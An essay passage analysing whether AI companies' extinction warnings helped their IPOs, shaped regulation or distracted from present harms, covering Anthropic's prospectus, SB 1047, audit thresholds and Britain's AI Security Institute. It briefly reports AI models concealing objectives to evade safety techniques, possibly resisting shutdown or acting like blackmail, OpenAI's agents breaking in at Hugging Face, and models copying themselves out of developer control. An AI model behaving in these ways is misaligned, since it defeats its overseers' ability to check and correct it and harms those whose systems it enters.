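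OpenAI fared worse. Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The alarm may not be the only reason for the delay, because *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that the company was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation. By December OpenAI had cut a private fundraising plan from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The warnings may have contributed, but so may the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or investors' growing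 doubts about the cost of AI. Both companies were raising money amid the same public alarm, so the alarm alone can't explain why only one succeeded.

Critics can answer Kantrowitz by saying that the public was never the audience. Businesses provide most of both companies' revenue, and investors can buy shares in something they wouldn't want built near their homes. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds will also perform identically if AI kills everyone. The risk of extinction therefore gives an investor no financial reason to choose a supermarket chain over Anthropic, because the supermarket's shares would be worthless too. An investor who hears that AI might either transform the economy or kill everyone can value Anthropic on the first possibility and ignore the second.

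This argument works better for extinction itself than for the political response to the risk. A ban on training new models would hurt Anthropic but not the supermarket. The companies also can't entirely separate investors from the public. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for individual investors. Data centres also need the consent of people who live near them. Serazio himself writes that the huge bets on AI will pay off only if people agree to use it throughout their working and private lives.

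### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In the United States, investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters if a prospectus misstates or leaves out an important fact. Before the filing, the AI industry website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that putting it in a signed legal document would be different.

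Anthropic included the warning in its IPO filing, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It said people inside and outside the company held this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes further passages about AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their safety "may decline". It said future models might also resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It warned that insurance might be unavailable because the whole industry might lack the capacity to cover a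 catastrophe caused by AI, a passage that also appears in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Those 93 pages, out of 335, also cover staff turnover, competition and other ordinary risks. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used only 38 pages to describe its risks when it sold shares in June. Few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

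The legal pressure on a prospectus is mostly towards disclosing more. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company failed to mention, but they have little reason to sue over a disclosed danger that never happened. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything. After Hubinger's post, leaving extinction out would have been risky even for a company whose directors thought he was wrong. The passage shows that Anthropic considered the risk important enough to disclose, but not that its directors believe in it.

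The prospectus is more useful for seeing how Anthropic sells itself to investors. If the critics are right, it should emphasise the danger in order to convey the technology's power. The founders' letter to shareholders contains one sentence of exactly this kind: "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The company also treats its models' ability to help build their successors as both its plan and a danger. It expects to lose to its rivals without that help, but it lists among its risks that models built this way could improve too fast for anyone to check them. Overall, though, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger, and tries to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously, so he may be quick to call a warning too quiet. But if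 executives thought that fear raised the share price, the prospectus was a good opportunity to emphasise the danger more.

### Tobacco and oil

Earlier industries with dangerous products mostly tried to hide the danger. In 1954 most of the large US cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company kept stressing the uncertainty in public. Executives in both industries evidently thought candour would cost them money, so frightening statements about a company's own product don't necessarily help its sales.

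But the warnings may affect sales differently in each case. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer can protect herself by quitting. A law firm can't protect itself from extinction by cancelling its Claude subscription, so the warning gives it little selfish reason to cancel. Oil is a closer parallel, because one driver who sells his car makes no noticeable difference to the climate. Oil companies still had reason to fear that governments would restrict their product, as AI companies do now. However, warnings about global warming don't make petrol seem like a better product. A warning about AI might raise people's opinion of the product while it frightens them, and we can't learn from the history of oil which effect is larger.

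Candour about extinction also doesn't show that a company is candid about everything else. Garfinkle, who considers the safety fears valid, wonders whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to discuss than concerns about the present. A cigarette maker that denied causing cancer was denying harm it had already done to its customers. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be denying that its chatbot had harmed a user, and an executive could do that while warning about superintelligence.

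The tobacco companies also had a legal reason to stay silent, since anything they admitted to knowing could help a plaintiff. Nobody could sue an AI company after an extinction, but survivors of a smaller disaster could. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the developers knew, and they could use the companies' own warnings as evidence.

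## Have the warnings won companies the rules they want?

A company can also benefit from giving a warning if politicians respond with rules that suit the company. In regulatory capture, firms shape the rules that apply to them to their own advantage. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), industries like AI are especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know less than those companies turn to them for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not involve bribery or any other corruption.

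Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about whether the warnings bring stricter or looser rules. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think they lead to burdens that shut out small rivals and open models. The day after the extinction statement, an AI researcher explained the reasoning in The Conversation. Competitors could copy ChatGPT because researchers had already published almost everything needed to build it, and according to a memo reportedly leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors. Government licences could provide one. Ryan Calo complained in Undark that talk of extinction brings companies easier rules, with white papers and workshops in place of costly duties.

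We would expect companies that warn of extinction to ask for demanding laws if Ng and LeCun are right, but to resist such laws and offer promises instead if Calo is right.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists often use a model from Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* to explain how sincere and selfish people come to support the same law. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some were even afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists' campaign gives politicians a respectable reason to pass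 a law that also enriches the bootleggers.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. Andreessen also had a financial interest, since his firm invests in the start-ups that such a cartel would exclude.

Bootleggers ignore the law that enriches them, but an AI company that asks for regulation would have to obey it. An older example of Yandle's fits AI companies better. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as London cloth. The rule also applied to the Londoners, but it cost them nothing because they already met it. When an AI company supports a safety rule, we should therefore ask how much of the required work it already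 does.

The model is not a test of whether a rule is good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it, and compulsory tests might prevent a disaster even though they help OpenAI.

### Altman asks for a licence

The best evidence for the moat theory is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself out of its developer's control.

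Altman said repeatedly that he wanted to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He thought it would be easiest to draw the line by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he would have preferred to draw it by what the model can do. He suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

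Those exemptions answer the simplest version of the charge, but they would protect a small company only while it stayed small. Under Altman's plan, a start-up would need a licence just when its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's. By then OpenAI might have spent years advising the licensing agency. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not meant for what models could do at the time, so the plan would have put little burden on GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the most capable models, Altman said there were dangers but also benefits, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

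Gary Marcus, who testified beside him and also wanted an agency, warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players" because only big companies can bear the burden, and nothing else changes. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people sue the companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted different rules for different uses of AI. IBM is large but was not among the leaders in building such models, so rules that protected those leaders from competition would have kept it out too.

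Six days later OpenAI went further and argued for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. Congress didn't create a licensing agency, and Altman later abandoned the idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. If OpenAI wanted licences to protect it from competitors, it stopped supporting them while those competitors were catching up, when it would have needed the protection most.

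### Softer rules in Europe

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits Calo's theory better. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the EU's AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk". That label brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model from which it developed ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

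OpenAI wanted the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. It also objected to treating every use of AI in education and employment as high risk, since some uses seemed harmless to it, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions that a teacher would review. And it wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

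The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the developers of the underlying models a shorter list of duties instead. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

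We can't tell how much of this OpenAI caused, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. Both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for a high-risk purpose, not on the often larger companies that build the general-purpose system. This would move costs from developers to their customers, which is a form of capture, though not one that shuts out rival developers.

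It is even harder to credit the result to extinction warnings. OpenAI wrote its paper about products already on sale, eight months before the extinction statement. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also imposes extra testing and reporting duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models and exempts many smaller open-source models from some requirements. If the warnings influenced those provisions, they made the law more demanding for the leading companies than for small rivals.

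### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the companies had to take a position on a proposed binding law about catastrophic risks, California's Senate Bill 1047. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, the bill applied to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Companies would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down.

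OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it. The company argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was slightly unfair, since the company did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But it objected mainly to who would regulate, and hardly at all to the tests the bill required.

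OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported. One would give the US AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, another would widen access to the resources needed for AI research, and the third would pay for AI education. As the company described them, none would have required it to do anything, and wider access to research resources might even have helped its future competitors. On this evidence, OpenAI wanted light rules more than barriers to entry. Calo's theory doesn't fit perfectly either, because the company said that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, both harms that AI already causes. That was a small concession if such laws fell mainly on employers and people who make deepfakes.

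On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they accepted some of its changes. One stopped the state's attorney general from suing a developer over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or become imminent. In its letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had suggested.

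Anthropic helped to weaken a bill that would bind it, and then gave the weaker version lukewarm support. Many companies help to weaken bills that would bind them, but few big AI developers gave this one even lukewarm support. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, urged Newsom to veto it.

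The bill's strongest supporters included academics with no AI company to protect. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model.

In Yandle's terms, most of the supposed bootleggers opposed SB 1047, the bill the Baptists wanted. Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The companies' opposition is strong evidence against the idea that big AI companies welcome any regulation that follows from extinction warnings. It is weaker evidence about whether they want licences, because a company could dislike SB 1047 and still want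 a law that kept others out of the market.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, after Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported that year, exempted start-ups. The law requires large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own revenue was far above that limit. Amodei said Anthropic had backed the exemption, had proposed an early version of it, and counted start-ups among its most important customers.

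His reply answers the charge that Anthropic was trying to burden start-ups, at least in this case, but it doesn't rule out the London weavers' strategy. The law required little new work from Anthropic, which had been publishing such plans since 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published plans before SB 53 passed, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors.

Limits on chip exports would have been a better example for Sacks, because of all the rules Anthropic has supported, they put its rivals at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic has campaigned for strict limits on sales of advanced chips to China, where several companies build powerful models that anyone can download. The limits make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic, which can still buy chips. Nvidia, which loses sales, has lobbied against them. Amodei argues for the limits on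 national security grounds and may well be sincere.

### Promises and mandatory rules in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI again asked for binding rules, calling on 9 September for national safety rules, Reuters reported. In March 2025 it had instead asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws and rely on a voluntary partnership with the government. A call for national rules is hard to judge without knowing what they would replace. If a weak federal law overrode stricter state laws, companies would have fewer duties than before, even though the new ones were mandatory.

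OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. This was another change for OpenAI, which in 2024 had wanted California to leave frontier models to the federal government. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm the models caused.

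That defence matters more to the question of capture than the certificates do, because it would let a large company pay for certification and gain legal protection that a smaller one might not be able to afford. Certification without the defence would mostly be a cost. Whether support for the two bills is evidence for or against capture therefore depends on how much legal protection the companies were seeking in return for outside checks.

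On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Calo predicted something close to this in 2023, although an external auditor goes further than the workshop in that prediction.

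The accord would be a victory for the companies if it replaced a binding law that would otherwise have passed. If Congress was not going to act anyway, a weak promise may be better than none. It is also hard to treat the accord as a reward for warning people, because Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses such warnings, signed the same terms as Anthropic.

### Who would pay for an audit?

Some of the newer laws apply only to companies with large revenues. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large developers with revenue of more than $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53. If an audit costs $10 million a year whatever the size of the company, it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, so the threshold helps smaller developers by exempting them.

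| Developer's annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue if everyone must pay | Share with the $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

If everyone had to pay to comply, the law would be a real barrier to small companies and hardly noticeable to the largest. The threshold removes that barrier. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have to pay, but a university group that gives its model away would not. The threshold therefore puts the firms that warn at a disadvantage relative to start-ups. The burden is heaviest for companies just above $500 million, which have to pay the full cost without the leaders' income.

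The threshold also exempts some well-funded competitors. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a powerful model and still have too little revenue to need an audit. This weakens the law if its aim is to catch dangerous models, and it is another reason to doubt that big companies would have designed the law for their own benefit.

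For companies above the threshold, the added cost depends on what each already does. If one company already spends $8 million a year on outside evaluation that satisfies the law, it must spend only $2 million more, while a rival that spends nothing must spend the full $10 million. Like the weavers, the careful company gains an advantage over its rival, but $8 million is a tiny sum for companies of this size.

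Delaying a model could cost a company much more than the audit itself. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the latest quarter before it sold shares. If an auditor's findings delayed a new model by a month and that cut the month's revenue by 5 per cent, the company would lose $280 million, 28 times the audit fee. A company confident that its models would pass could accept that risk more easily than a rival that expected trouble. So companies' views on what should happen after a bad audit are more informative than their willingness to pay an auditor.

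### What would count as capture

The companies' records differ too much for a single verdict. OpenAI has mostly asked for strict rules in general terms or for future systems, and has opposed or softened specific rules that would soon have applied to it. Its support for the California bills in 2026 is an exception if those bills would impose real costs on it. Its record supports Calo's version of the charge better than Ng's.

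Anthropic has more often backed binding laws that apply to itself, after trying to make them less demanding, and has supported exemptions for small companies. That is poor evidence that it is trying to shut out start-ups, though its position on chip exports helps it against Chinese rivals. Its support for audits and published plans would be more persuasive if these measures were a greater burden on it. In February 2026 it dropped a far more burdensome commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

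A company's view of extinction risk reveals little about its lobbying, as Google and Meta show. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, while LeCun, then at Meta, ridiculed such fears, yet both companies objected to SB 1047. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. Andreessen's firm has opposed both extinction warnings and SB 1047, and in 2025 it helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the group's first donors. Critics who want to know whether lobbyists are shaping AI law for private gain need to look at the companies that play down the danger as well.

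A company's support for one law can't settle the question, because it might support one law that happens to help it and another that hurts it. Researchers would have to list the main bills, estimate what each would cost the company and its rivals, and compare those estimates with what the company's lobbyists asked for in private. It would be evidence of capture if the company supported the rules that cost its rivals more than itself and opposed the rest.

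## Have the warnings drawn attention, money or law away from present harms?

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about the harm AI does now. But critics who call the warnings a distraction are mostly talking about institutions, such as a parliament with limited sitting days or a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

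### The argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' argument from their articles and interviews and makes its premises explicit. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

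Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes away from work on present harms. Investment did rise, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, and more investment could pay for work on both existential risk and present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics and campaigners with nothing to sell. Executives also had plenty of influence in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Self-regulation by companies could distract from present harms, but companies tend to want it whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

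Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which they think suggests that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. These are only two incidents, though, and an executive facing a scandal has little choice but to talk about it.

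On legislation, their main example is California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks. This shows that a governor who was not persuaded by one bill on catastrophic risks could still act on present harms. It is weaker evidence of what happens where politicians take the warnings seriously, which is where we would expect to find a distraction.

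The reconstruction also makes the critics' task too hard, because its first premise requires all four effects when a critic needs only one that displaces something. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean prejudice out of their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence might think that useless. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which doesn't rule out a small or unmeasured effect.

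### Finite attention

Most critics say the warnings displace other work but don't explain how. Richards and colleagues offer an explanation. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. If lawmakers and researchers design their work around superintelligence, they may have too little time for surveillance or workers' rights.

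Their examples suggest that rules meant to prevent extinction could make present harms harder to deal with. A ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their work might contribute to extinction, they might spend less time checking whether that work was reproducible or reinforced social biases.

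Richards and colleagues add that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms but "the converse is not true". They think that dealing with known harms will also reduce the chance of extinction. If they are wrong, work on known harms, such as those from hiring software, could well take time away from containing a superintelligence. They also mention that work on extinction can help with known harms, since methods for detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems would help against both dangers.

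Even if attention is finite, extinction warnings can draw it from subjects other than AI, without reducing the attention paid to present harms. Suppose a legislative committee spends 10 of its 100 days on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it spends 30 days on AI, half of them on extinction, and takes the extra time from roads or farming. Present harms now make up only half of the committee's AI work, but it spends 15 days on them instead of 10. A critic and a supporter of the warnings will disagree about whether they were a distraction or a benefit if the critic looks at the share and the supporter counts the days.

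Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She has said the existential risk she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. The 2023 extinction statement calls for making the risk of extinction a "priority", as Calo noted, but it doesn't rank that risk above biased software.

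The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) that extinction diverts attention from other issues because it makes such good headlines. They say it pushes aside problems with AI such as algorithmic bias and invented legal citations, as well as nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes and AI's medical benefits. They cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which most respondents were concerned about immediate problems, such as results that entrench bias. The poll fits poorly with their claim, since many of these scientists must have heard the extinction warnings and were still worried about bias. But it was about the use of AI in science, so it can't show whether the warnings divert attention in politics. Jecker and colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other issues, which assumes that institutions can attend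 to both.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They think work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary, but not when people adopt longtermism, the view that the distant future should dominate our decisions. Suppose 10 trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10 million lives on average, more than almost any programme for people alive today could save. The rights to privacy and a fair trial don't fit into such a calculation, so they tend to be left out.

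This is a good reason to expect longtermists to neglect present harms, but many people who warn about AI don't need to count future generations to justify their concern. About 8 billion people are alive today, so even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, means an expected 800 million deaths among them.

Loi and colleagues also trace how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gained influence in Washington. It paid for a fellowship that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. But only one of the nine forums the senators held in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In May 2024 the senators published a plan whose most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI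 research and development outside defence. If that process drew attention or money away from present harms, it went mainly to promoting AI.

### The first measurements

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, made what seems to have been the first attempt to measure whether the warnings had taken attention or resources away from present harms. He said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those worried about present harms. He looked at new policy, Google searches, AI ethics researchers' Twitter follower counts, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but that together they gave some reason to believe the warnings had not had this effect.

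The main policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights since the warnings began. The exception was the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that extinction risk was crowding out present harms, but thought it natural for an international meeting to focus on dangers that cross borders.

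For the Google searches, he estimated how interest in a topic changes when interest in existential risk from AI rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much searches normally vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to above 62 per cent of its readings. The last column shows how searches actually changed after the warnings of spring 2023, compared with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings.

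| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Grunewald tested 14 topics, and for ten of them the interval includes zero, so the results are consistent with no effect. Among the other four, search interest fell for two subjects, copyright and AI ethics, and rose for a campaign group and for Bender, a critic of the warnings. People who read about extinction may have searched for Bender because journalists asked her to rebut the warnings, which wouldn't mean they became more interested in present harms such as wrongful arrests. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, as Grunewald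 pointed out, because most copyright disputes have nothing to do with AI.

His estimates also depend on a simple causal model, in which general interest in AI is the only outside influence on both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topic. That is unlikely to be true. A Senate hearing where witnesses discuss both extinction and copyright, for example, would increase searches for both. His estimates would then include the extra copyright searches as an effect of the extinction warnings, which could hide a real displacement. Grunewald admitted that the model was inaccurate and called the result weak evidence.

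The Twitter figures have a similar weakness. AI ethics researchers gained followers at least as fast during the warnings as before them, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender all saw sudden jumps, but all three were publicly disputing the warnings at the time. Grunewald also looked at environmentalism and found no clear answer. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so concern about climate change might have distracted people from it, but rich countries had largely brought their air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate.

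All this evidence ends within nine months of the pause letter, which is too soon to show an effect on most laws and many grants. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was the best example of a policy that addressed both kinds of risk.

### Britain drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), looks at first like the clearest case of warnings drawing attention away from present harms. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and narrowed its job. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that it would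 not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute kept its interest in the risk of losing control of AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok. But Kyle ended his letter by writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. The institute's first grant fund also pays for research into the oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. This fits the distraction argument, which predicts that an institute would give up work on bias and keep work on loss of control.

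Kyle still included some present harms, however. He created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and his letter mentions fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals already use AI to commit. His distinction was more between security and social policy than between future and present harms.

His stated reasons had little to do with extinction. He said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced them alongside a new agreement with Anthropic. Meyer saw the change as part of a strategy of aligning with the Trump administration. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. A government with these priorities would have had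 reason to drop bias even if nobody had warned of extinction.

But without the warnings, the institute might never have existed. Sunak founded it amid the alarm of 2023, and before 2025 it had invited applications for grants on manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. In this case the warnings probably helped bring some money to present harms, though a different government then withdrew it.

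Kyle said his own department would deal with bias instead, partly through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. It opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, the value of two of the largest grants from AISI's new fund. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms that AISI had dropped. If it had none, people judged by biased software lost out, whatever the government's reasons.

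### Europe delays its rules

The European Union also postponed rules on present harms. Most of the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026. These include checking for bias in software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to law firm commentary in The National Law Review.

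Meanwhile, the Act's duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These developers must assess "systemic" risks, which under the EU's voluntary code of practice include people losing control of a model and a model helping someone make a biological weapon. So the rules most relevant to extinction are in force, while many of those on hiring, credit and policing are not.

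The history of the delay points to business lobbying, although the order in which the rules took effect looks like displacement. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both sets of duties. When the European Commission proposed the delay that November, it said that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. Standards for hundreds of uses take longer to write than a code for a handful of developers. A critic could still argue that officials worked harder on the code because they feared extinction, and the Commission's staffing records would help test that.

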